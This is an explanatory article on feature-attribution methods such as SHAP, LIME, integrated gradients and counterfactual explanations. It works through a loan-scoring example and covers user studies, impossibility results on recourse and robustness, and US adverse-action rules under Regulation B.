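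Främling's 2023 tests include a similar case, although he doesn't discuss it as one. One of his functions is a sum of four curves, and the curve for x₄ is 2x₄⁴ − 1.5x₄². At x₄ = 0.81, its exact contribution relative to the average of the data is −0.04, and the sampled Shapley values also average −0.04 over 50 runs. The slope of the curve there is about +1.8, so a small increase in x₄ raises the output. LIME gives x₄ an average of +0.216. A user who relied on the sign of the Shapley value to decide whether to raise x₄ would get the wrong answer, as would one who used LIME's sign for a comparison with the average.

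On the Titanic data, the two methods also give the ticket price attributions of opposite sign for an eight-year-old boy, −0.056 with Shapley values and +0.090 with LIME. These are again averages over 50 runs, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, likewise report notable differences in sign and size between explanation methods for decision-tree models, on artificial and public data.

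Many people read a direction of change into these charts. Collaris and colleagues ran two online experiments in which 546 participants in total saw SHAP values for the predicted price of a house in Boston. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% of participants expected it to rise or fall, although SHAP values alone don't contain that information. The researchers say this matches a 2022 study of data scientists' mental models by Collaris and other co-authors, which found that users may expect a change in an important feature to change the prediction, even with methods that don't guarantee it.

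The 91% may not all come from reading the bars. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense, such as knowing that more crime lowers house prices. Asking about a house in a very safe area could show which they used. Its low crime rate would probably get a positive bar, so participants who read the sign as a direction would answer that more crime raises the price, while those who used common sense would answer that it lowers the price.

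### Size depends on the output scale

Classifiers can express the same prediction as a probability p or as log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the lender sets the log odds of repayment at (score − 65)/10. The applicant who just passed then has log odds of 0 and a probability of 50%, and the refused applicant has log odds of −1 and a probability of 26.9%. Integrated gradients with the applicant who just passed as the baseline gives:

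| Output | Income | History | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in points | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10 |
| Log odds | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Probability, in percentage points | −11.6 | −6.9 | −4.6 | −23.1 |

The same contribution in log odds can correspond to different changes in percentage points. If an applicant has 85 points and the baseline has 95, and they differ on each feature by the same amounts as before, income still contributes −0.5 in log odds. But it contributes −3.6 percentage points instead of −11.6, because both probabilities are close to 100%.

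With a background sample, the ranking of the features can change as well. Consider an applicant with log odds of 0 and three past applicants. The first differs only in having a much lower income, which gives log odds of −6 and a probability of 0.2%. The other two differ only in having more debt, which gives each of them log odds of −2 and a probability of 11.9%. These are the average contributions:

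| Output | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds | (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2 | (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.33 |
| Probability, in percentage points | (49.8 + 0 + 0)/3 = 16.6 | (0 + 38.1 + 38.1)/3 = 25.4 |

Income ranks first when attributions are measured in log odds, but debt does when they are measured in probability. The log-odds attributions include the full drop to −6, whereas the probability is already below 2% at log odds of −4 and can hardly fall further.

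A contribution's sign can even change when the model's output is expressed as a probability instead of log odds. If an applicant with log odds of 0 differs in only one feature from three past applicants with log odds of +6, −2 and −2, that feature contributes −0.67 in log odds but +8.8 percentage points in probability, averaged over the three. This can't happen with a single baseline if the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, because the probability then moves in the same direction as the log odds at every step.

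The right scale depends on the purpose. Log odds suit a developer checking a logistic regression, because the model is linear on that scale and the methods agree. Most applicants will find a probability or a score easier to understand. The lender should label the axis with whichever scale it uses.

Users don't reliably work out the scale for themselves. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners use explanation software. One, who did not fully understand what SHAP values were, accepted the scale anyway: "Maybe it's easier to judge relationships using log-odds instead of predicted value."

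They then surveyed 197 people with experience of building machine learning models. Half saw SHAP charts, and the other half saw charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. All of them had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis of the charts for single predictions, and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate description. More than half (54.6%) didn't understand the charts at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data.

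Readers can also misread sizes when they are given as percentages of the total. The refused applicant's +5 for income is 167% of the 3-point lead over the average applicant, because debt subtracts 2 points. Främling objects that SHAP and LIME values, unlike importance and utility, have no fixed range, so a reader can't judge whether one value is large without seeing the others. With a signed chart, the lender can print the score's range and the pass mark, so the applicant can see that 5 points is half of their shortfall.

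### Where a zero can come from

The refused applicant's zero for history came from matching the baseline. In Främling's example with the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, every input matches the average. He trained a linear model to reproduce that function and ran each method 50 times:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Exact contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
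| Sampled Shapley values, average of 50 runs | 0.004 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| LIME, average of 50 runs | −0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

The averages are close to zero, but individual runs vary so much that the signs change at random from one to the next. Främling therefore calls the Shapley and LIME bar charts misleading and points out that his own method gives the same bars every time.

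The exact Shapley values are zero, though, so the changing signs come from the estimation, as they did for the refused applicant's history with 40 randomly drawn applicants. With 100 random rows, the standard error for x₁ would be about 0.012. A chart that scales its axis to fit the longest bar will show an error of that size at full width. x₁ can contribute at most 0.2 in either direction, and on an axis from −0.2 to +0.2 the bar would be barely visible.

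With exact values, the chart would still be a null explanation, which is Främling's other objection.

Collaris and colleagues describe LIME's numbers as approximate rates of change, which would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 here, but the LIME row shows different values. The version Främling used must have measured something closer to a contribution, probably because it sorted each feature's values into a few groups. To interpret a zero, users of LIME need to know which of the two their software reports.

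A feature can also get a zero when it differs from its baseline value but its effects cancel. A customer who uses the full card limit scores 0, the same as someone with an unused card, so card use contributes 0 when the unused card is the baseline. Yet the slope at the full limit is −4, and using half the limit would raise the score to 1, the highest possible.

Cancellation between features is harder to notice. Suppose a lender adds 10 points for a second credit card if the applicant has low debt, and subtracts 10 if the debt is high. An applicant has a second card and high debt, and the baseline has no second card and low debt. Adding the card before raising the debt raises the score by 10, and adding it afterwards lowers the score by 10, so the card's Shapley value is 0. Integrated gradients also gives 0, even though this applicant would gain 10 points by giving up the card.

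With a background sample, positive and negative comparisons can cancel too, as +3 and −3 did for the applicant's history in an earlier example. A user who sees a zero can look into it as follows:

1. Compare the feature's value with the baseline's value. If they are the same, the zero describes that match.
2. Put this feature alone back to its baseline value and run the model. If the output changes, an interaction with other features has produced the zero.
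3. Vary the feature over its whole range. If the output changes, the feature matters to the model for this input.
4. If the baseline is a background sample, look at the separate comparisons.

If the output never changes, the model may ignore the feature, or the feature may be one of several that can replace each other, like the steady salary and the guarantor.

### What people get from the charts

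Collaris and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to find out whether SHAP's more elaborate charts help people. They compared three displays. The bar chart has one bar per feature, extending left or right from zero. The waterfall plot starts at the model's average prediction and places the contributions end to end until they reach the prediction being explained. The force plot puts the contributions in one horizontal band, with the positive ones on one side of the prediction and the negative ones on the other.

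The first experiment had 267 participants after exclusions, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of the displays, for two different houses, and answered nine questions about each. These are the shares of correct answers that the researchers' regression implies for a typical participant:

| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features contribute most (2 questions) | 87% | 88% | 77% |
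| Positive and negative effects (4 questions) | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding contributions together (3 questions) | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The bar chart and the waterfall plot did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The force plot did worse, mainly among people who saw it first. The researchers acknowledge that its horizontal layout may partly explain this result. A data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study had the same trouble with a force plot, asking, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?"

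The second row includes the questions about increasing a feature, which nobody can answer from SHAP values, so its low figures don't mean that most people can't tell a positive bar from a negative one.

In the second experiment, 279 other people saw redesigned versions, with a waterfall plot that runs from top to bottom and a force plot with the positive contributions on the right. Their results were much the same. Across both experiments, people who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the plain bar chart.

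The waterfall and force plots mark the average prediction but the bar chart doesn't, so a reader of the bar chart is less likely to notice that there is a baseline. All the displays used the average prediction as the baseline, and Kaur and colleagues didn't vary the baseline either, so neither study can show whether people notice when the baseline changes, or whether a phrase like "compared with an applicant who just passed" prevents mistakes.

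Kaur and colleagues also found that people can read a chart correctly and still draw a bad conclusion. They had changed the age of 10% of the high earners in their income data to 38, as happens when someone fills in missing ages with the average. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, so the spike at 38 in the chart described the model correctly. One participant who saw the spike commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed a problem.

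In the survey, the researchers showed some people charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but few voiced suspicion, and they rated the model about equally ready for use. Participants with longer experience of machine learning tended to be more sceptical.

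### Signed bars beside importance and utility

Främling calls his display of importance and utility, with its pale and solid bars, a potential influence plot. For the refused applicant, the two kinds of display contain these numbers, all in points:

| | Signed bar, against the average applicant | Signed bar, against the applicant who just passed | Pale bar | Solid part | Empty part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
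| Income | +5 | −5 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| History | 0 | −3 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Debt | −2 | −2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

History has no bar in the first signed chart, but it has 15 points of room in Främling's display. His display also stays the same whichever applicant the lender uses for comparison, so it can't show that the refused applicant earns more than average, or how the 10 missing points divide among the features. A reader could also easily mistake the solid part of the debt bar for the amount of debt, although it gets longer as the debt gets smaller.

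Främling adds in his 2024 paper that the empty part of a bar shows which changes might be worth trying first, but not how hard they would be to make. He also notes that changing one feature can alter the bars of the others.

*Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* describes influence as less understandable than importance and utility, which is a claim about readers. Främling's 2023 paper makes a similar case for his display and supports it with example plots and measurements of how much each method varies between runs, but it includes no test with users. Collaris and colleagues did test users, though only on signed charts. Their results are a reason to prefer a bar chart to a force plot, but don't show whether people would understand Främling's display better than either.

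A fair comparison would show each display to a different group of people and ask both groups why this applicant scored above average and which feature has the most room to improve. The signed chart contains the answer to the first question and Främling's display contains the answer to the second, so asking only one of the questions would largely determine which display did better.

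## Deciding what to change

Neither a signed chart nor Främling's display is a plan for getting the loan. The refused applicant has 55 points and needs 10 more. Researchers use the word recourse for a change that would supply them and that the applicant could actually make. With the lender's formula, finding candidates takes only arithmetic:

| Change | From | To | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
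| Raise income | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Improve history | 0.5 | about 0.83 | 10 |
| Clear the debt | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Change all three by 0.1 | (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 |

Income has the most room to raise the score. A user who decided what to change from the contributions against the average applicant (+5, 0, −2) would instead leave income alone and reduce the debt, but bringing debt down to the average gains only 2 points. The contributions against the applicant who just passed (−5, −3, −2) match the last row of the table, which is one of many ways to close the gap. The slope is more useful here, because dividing the missing 10 points by income's slope of 50 gives the necessary rise in income, 0.2.

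The applicant knows how hard each change would be, but none of these numbers reflects it. If the income scale runs from 0 to 100,000 dollars, the applicant needs a raise of 20,000 dollars a year. That raise might take years, and a better credit history mostly takes time, while someone with savings could pay off the debt this week.

### What a contribution leaves open

A user of a complicated model may have the contributions but no formula for calculating the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that in this case the contributions alone guarantee nothing about what happens when a feature changes.

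A change to the loan formula illustrates their argument. Keep the points for history and debt, but suppose the lender might be using either of two rules for income, with straight lines between the values shown:

| Income | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points under the lender's rule | 25 | 27.5 | 30 | 32.5 |
| Points under the second rule | 25 | 32.5 | 30 | 27.5 |

Both rules give 30 points at the applicant's income and 25 at the baseline, which is the average income, so income contributes +5 under both. But a small raise would increase the applicant's score under the first rule and lower it under the second. Knowing the two incomes doesn't help a user tell which rule is in use.

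Conversely, a third rule could match the lender's from 0.55 upwards but give 35 points at 0.50. The contribution would then be −5, but every raise would have the same effect as before.

The theorem covers a wide range of cases, under these conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues call this linearity, but it differs from the axiom of that name, which concerns sums of models. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both this condition and completeness.
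- Some of the baseline values lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. In the example, the baseline income of 0.50 lies outside the range from 0.55 to 0.65.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in any way the user might ask about near the input and continue in straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks built from ReLUs meet this condition at moderate size.

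Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and a feature contribution equal to that number.

A user sees the contribution and has to say whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that the user's lowest chance of being right over all rising models, plus the lowest chance over all falling models, is at most 1. A coin toss already reaches 1, with 0.5 and 0.5, and so does always answering "rises", with 1 and 0. The proof uses the pair of income rules. A user who sees +5 and answers "rises" with probability p is right with probability p under the first rule and 1 − p under the second.

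The theorem concerns the worst case. A rule of thumb that worked for all but a few networks would still have a total of at most 1, so the theorem doesn't predict how often users of real models are wrong.

To get an average error rate, Bilodeau and colleagues take the models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard bell curve, and explain the output at x = 1. They state that the contribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models, provided the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1. That condition is not enough, because with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models. With a background sample that is half −0.8 and half 0.8, they differ for about 31%. The result seems to hold only when the baseline's average is near zero, so this is another case where the outcome depends mostly on the choice of baseline.

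They illustrate the stakes with a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a rule had no effect on overall survival. This reading is risky because effects can cancel. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because a trial either applies a rule or doesn't, and the proof only works for features with more than a few possible values.

### How contributions did in experiments

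Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, on five tabular data sets (including one on credit approval) and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether the average output was higher when the feature was above its present value or below it. They tried to predict this result from the feature's contribution. If the contribution was above a threshold, they predicted that raising the feature raises the output. They tried 40 thresholds.

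SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. They did no better at a second task, telling whether the output responds to a feature at all. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

A simple linear model would also produce a poor result in the first task. A rule that looks only at debt's contribution relative to the average would be wrong for about half of the loan applicants, because that contribution is positive for anyone with below-average debt. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. For SHAP and integrated gradients, though, this requires dividing the contribution by the feature's distance from its baseline, which their test didn't do.

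This probably explains why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was zero, which was the average after rescaling. With the minimum as the baseline, every feature is at or above its baseline value, so in a linear model the contribution has the same sign as the slope. The experiments are good evidence against reading the sign as a direction, but weaker evidence about a reader who also sees the feature's value and its baseline value.

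### Ways around the theorem

One reply is to use a simpler class of models. If a lender's score never falls as income rises, whatever the other features are, the two income rules above can't both be candidates. Making the model smooth isn't enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues report that the theorem still holds when there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

A second reply is to ask only about very small changes. For a small enough step, the slope can provably always separate a feature with a clear effect from one with a negligible effect. Contributions from SHAP and integrated gradients still can't, because they depend on the model's output at a distant baseline. But a very small change doesn't help someone much if they need 10 points. If the lender stopped counting income above 0.7, the slope at 0.6 would still be 50, so the applicant would aim for 0.8 to gain 10 points and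 would gain only 5.

The most direct approach is to query the model. A user who can run it can set debt to zero and see that the score is 65. Testing whether a feature matters anywhere within a range takes more runs the faster the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. Five evenly spaced values are enough, because an effect of that size would show at one or more of them. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

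Applicants usually can't run the lender's model, so the lender has to do this for them or offer a form where they can try out changes.

### When similar people need different advice

It seems fair to give two almost identical applicants almost the same advice. Researchers call an explanation robust if small changes in the input never change it abruptly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that robustness can conflict with recourse.

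"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" treats an attribution as a direction in which to change the input. The attribution provides recourse if moving far enough in that direction leads to an input that satisfies the user and is within reach. If no such input is within reach, any attribution is allowed. The paper shows that, for every reasonable way of measuring what satisfies the user, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both be robust and always provide recourse.

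The function x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. From x = 3, only a move to the right works, and from x = −3, only a move to the left. Between −0.75 and 0.75, a move in either direction works. An attribution must therefore be positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a user at that point gets no advice even though both directions would work.

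The third researcher encountered such a model himself when he applied for a Dutch railways travel card and couldn't work out why his photograph was rejected. The paper describes a made-up checker that accepts a photograph if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all produced flat attributions that gave no useful direction for changing it, even though darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

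The definition doesn't fit signed contributions very well. Reading −5, −3 and −2 as a direction would mean lowering the refused applicant's income, history and debt, which lowers the score. The contributions against the average applicant, +5, 0 and −2, happen to give a direction that raises the score. This isn't a fault in contributions, because they were never meant as directions, but using them as advice can mislead people.

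The result also applies to explanations that give the nearest input with the other decision, since these are meant to show a direction for change. If everyone inside a circle is refused, someone at the exact centre is equally far from acceptance in every direction, and two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice. This problem disappears if every mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted, as with the loan formula. Fokkema and colleagues consider such models too simple for most purposes. They would put recourse before robustness, and they suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single direction. For the refused applicant, that set could be the table at the start of this section.

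Advice can also change because the lender retrains the model. Several models can fit the same data about equally well and still rank strongly correlated features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, infers from this that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable between models and complete, and proposes averaging the attributions of several models. An average may suit a developer, but an applicant who spends a year paying off a debt needs to know what the one model in use will do at the end of that year. A lender that gives such advice should therefore also say how long it holds.

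### Counterfactual SHAP

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, combine signed contributions with counterfactuals, the altered inputs that get a different decision. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, works as follows for a refused applicant:

1. Convert every feature to a percentile, so that differences in income and in debt are on the same scale.
2. Find the 100 past applicants closest to this one whom the model would accept.
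3. Use them as the background sample and compute Shapley values with independent replacement.
4. For each feature, compare the applicant's value with the average of the 100. If it is lower, the explanation adds an arrow pointing up, and if it is higher, an arrow pointing down.

Suppose the sample contained only two accepted applicants, at (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.45). Their average is (0.8, 0.45, 0.425), and the contributions are −10 for income, +1.5 for history and −1.5 for debt. The arrows point up for income and down for both history and debt. The arrow for history would be terrible advice, since a worse history lowers the score. Albini and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that people change only the features that count against them, which here are income and debt. (In their own examples, a high output means refusal, so those features have positive contributions.)

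The method was tested on simulated users. Each user changed only the top few features that counted against them, in the direction of the arrows and in random proportions, until the decision changed. Effort was measured as the total shift in percentiles. The models were ensembles of decision trees for home-equity credit, LendingClub loans and wine quality, each tested on up to 4,000 rejected cases.

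The strongest competitor was ordinary SHAP with a background sample drawn from everyone with the other decision, near or far. The table gives the percentage of cases where Counterfactual SHAP led to a cheaper change minus the percentage where it led to a more expensive one:

| Features the user may change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
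| LendingClub | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

Albini and colleagues write that their method beats the others on all three data sets, but it does worse on both credit data sets when only one feature is changed. That matters for a lender who wants to name a single main reason. The figures also show only how often the changes were easier to make, not how much easier.

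The number of neighbours makes a large difference, and using between 10 and 100 worked best. With only the nearest accepted applicant, the home-equity results ranged from −6.4 to −31.7. With 1,000 neighbours, the wine results fell to −37.0 when five features could change. Projecting the 100 neighbours onto the decision boundary, so that their average output is close to the pass mark, gave nearly the same results as using them directly.

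Ordinary SHAP doesn't provide a direction in which to change each feature, so the researchers gave it one fixed direction per feature, based on that feature's correlation with the correct answers in the training data. Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may therefore come from choosing directions for each person rather than from its background sample. Giving both methods the same directions would separate the two effects. The test also involved no real people, and it assumed that shifting income by ten percentiles is as hard as shifting debt by ten percentiles.

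### Searching for the smallest change

A user who wants to reverse the decision can skip the contributions and search for the smallest change to the input that does so. Wachter and co-authors proposed a well-known version of this search in 2018. Their method adjusts the input step by step to minimize the sum of two penalties, one for missing the desired prediction and one for distance from the original input.

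The answer depends on what counts as small. These are the costs of four changes that each bring the refused applicant to 65 points:

| Change | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes | Sum if income counts three times and history twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to 0.8 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.60 |
| History to 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Debt to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| All three, to about (0.73, 0.58, 0.45) | **0.16** | 0.26 | 0.61 |

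Straight-line distance favours small changes to every feature, while the plain sum favours changing the feature with the steepest slope. For someone who finds income hard to change, the answer in the last column is to clear the debt. The choice of distance measure therefore affects a search's answer as much as the baseline affects contributions. But every row has an advantage over a contribution, because the lender has run the model on the changed input and knows that it passes.

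Ordinary Shapley values can then explain the step from the applicant to the chosen input, with that input as the baseline. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) does this for a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200 who was refused a credit card but would get one at age 28 with a salary of $4,000. The model's score would rise from 0.2 to 0.95, with 53.3% of the rise attributed to salary and 46.7% to age. These shares can't help the applicant choose between the two changes, because the paper considers only explanations from which no change can be left out. The applicant would need both the higher salary and the eight-year wait.

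Another approach is to generate several counterfactuals and count how often each feature changes, as Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) do in *FLEX*. They excluded features such as a driver's age and sex, which drivers can't change. That is sensible for advice, but the excluded features get a count of zero however much the model relies on them.

### Which changes people prefer

The weights in the last column of the cost table were invented, and people differ in what they find hard. In a pilot study reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online workers 20 rejected loan applications and asked them to choose between two changes that would get each one approved. One change had the smaller plain sum, and the other had the smaller weighted sum, using weights the researchers had set themselves.

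Participants preferred the change with the smaller plain sum in 63.81% of cases. The researchers conclude that this measure doesn't capture preferences well enough. But they had picked only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so the figure shows how the plain sum compared with the other measure, not how often people prefer the smaller of any two changes. Their own weights matched the choices in only about 36% of cases.

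The reasons people gave are more informative. One participant would rather move from a private employer to the government than ask for a smaller loan, which contradicted the researchers' weights. Two others found the loan amount easiest to change, but one ranked the credit score second and the other ranked it last. Some participants chose a change only because the alternative required an implausibly large shift in one feature.

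In a second study over two days, with about 40 participants, Choudhury and colleagues estimated personal weights from each person's choices. They also assumed that people have a limit for each feature and reject any change beyond it. They report that this model predicted 84.37% of the preferred changes. A lender could learn an applicant's limits without any statistics by asking the refused applicant which features they can change and by how much, and could then search only within those limits.

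In all these studies, people made hypothetical choices about invented applications. Choosing "earn more" on a form is easier than earning more, so the studies show which advice people like but don't test whether they can follow it.

### Reasons for refusal in US law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. According to the passage that a contributor quotes in *reg b adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, these must be the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score (for example, "You had 55 points and needed 65").

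With a scoring formula, picking the principal reasons requires a comparison, and so a baseline. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. For the refused applicant, the two lead to different letters. The example assumes that the borderline group averages (0.7, 0.6, 0.4):

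| Comparison | Income | History | Debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at or just above the pass mark | −5 | −3 | −2 | income |
| All applicants | +5 | 0 | −2 | debt |

Under the second comparison, debt is the only possible reason, because it is the only factor on which the applicant does worse than average. An applicant who lowers their debt to that average will be refused again. The first comparison fits the question better. It is also close to Counterfactual SHAP, which compares the applicant with similar applicants who passed, but the sign for history still depends on who is in the borderline group.

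The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2014), stated in the 2014 edition of the commentary that complying with it in good faith protects a creditor under the Act. The Federal Reserve's copy includes amendments that took effect on July 18, 2025, so a lender should check the wording in force before choosing a method.

A principal reason isn't advice on what to change: under the first comparison, the letter would name income, even though clearing the debt would get the applicant the loan just as surely. A lender that wants to help can add a separate sentence: "With your current income and credit history, you would pass if you had no debt."

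### Changing the score and changing the outcome

That sentence is true of the formula, but an applicant who acts on it may change more than one feature. If the applicant clears the debt by closing old credit accounts and this lowers history from 0.5 to 0.3, the score is 59, still too low for the loan. A second job might add more points than the change in income alone would. If it raises income by 0.15 and the extra money reduces debt by 0.125, the applicant gains 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 points.

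Predicting such results requires a causal model, which describes how an action changes each feature and how the features change one another. Fokkema and colleagues describe work in which Karimi and co-authors search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the smallest change in features. The robustness result of Fokkema and colleagues also applies to many of these causal models. Albini and colleagues leave causal links out of their simulation of users and suggest them for later research.

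A causal model of the features still wouldn't show whether the applicant becomes more likely to repay. The lender's formula presumably gives points for low debt because past borrowers with little debt repaid more often. Debt payments may have left other borrowers short of money, in which case clearing the debt reduces the risk. Or cautious people may both borrow less and pay on time, in which case clearing the debt wouldn't reduce the risk, because it doesn't make the applicant more cautious. An applicant who clears the debt with emergency savings gets the same 65 points under either explanation, and may be more likely to miss a payment after losing a job.

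Every method in this section analyzes only the score, so none can distinguish these cases. To advise people on repaying, a lender needs data on what happened to borrowers who made the change, for instance from a trial that offers debt help to randomly chosen applicants.
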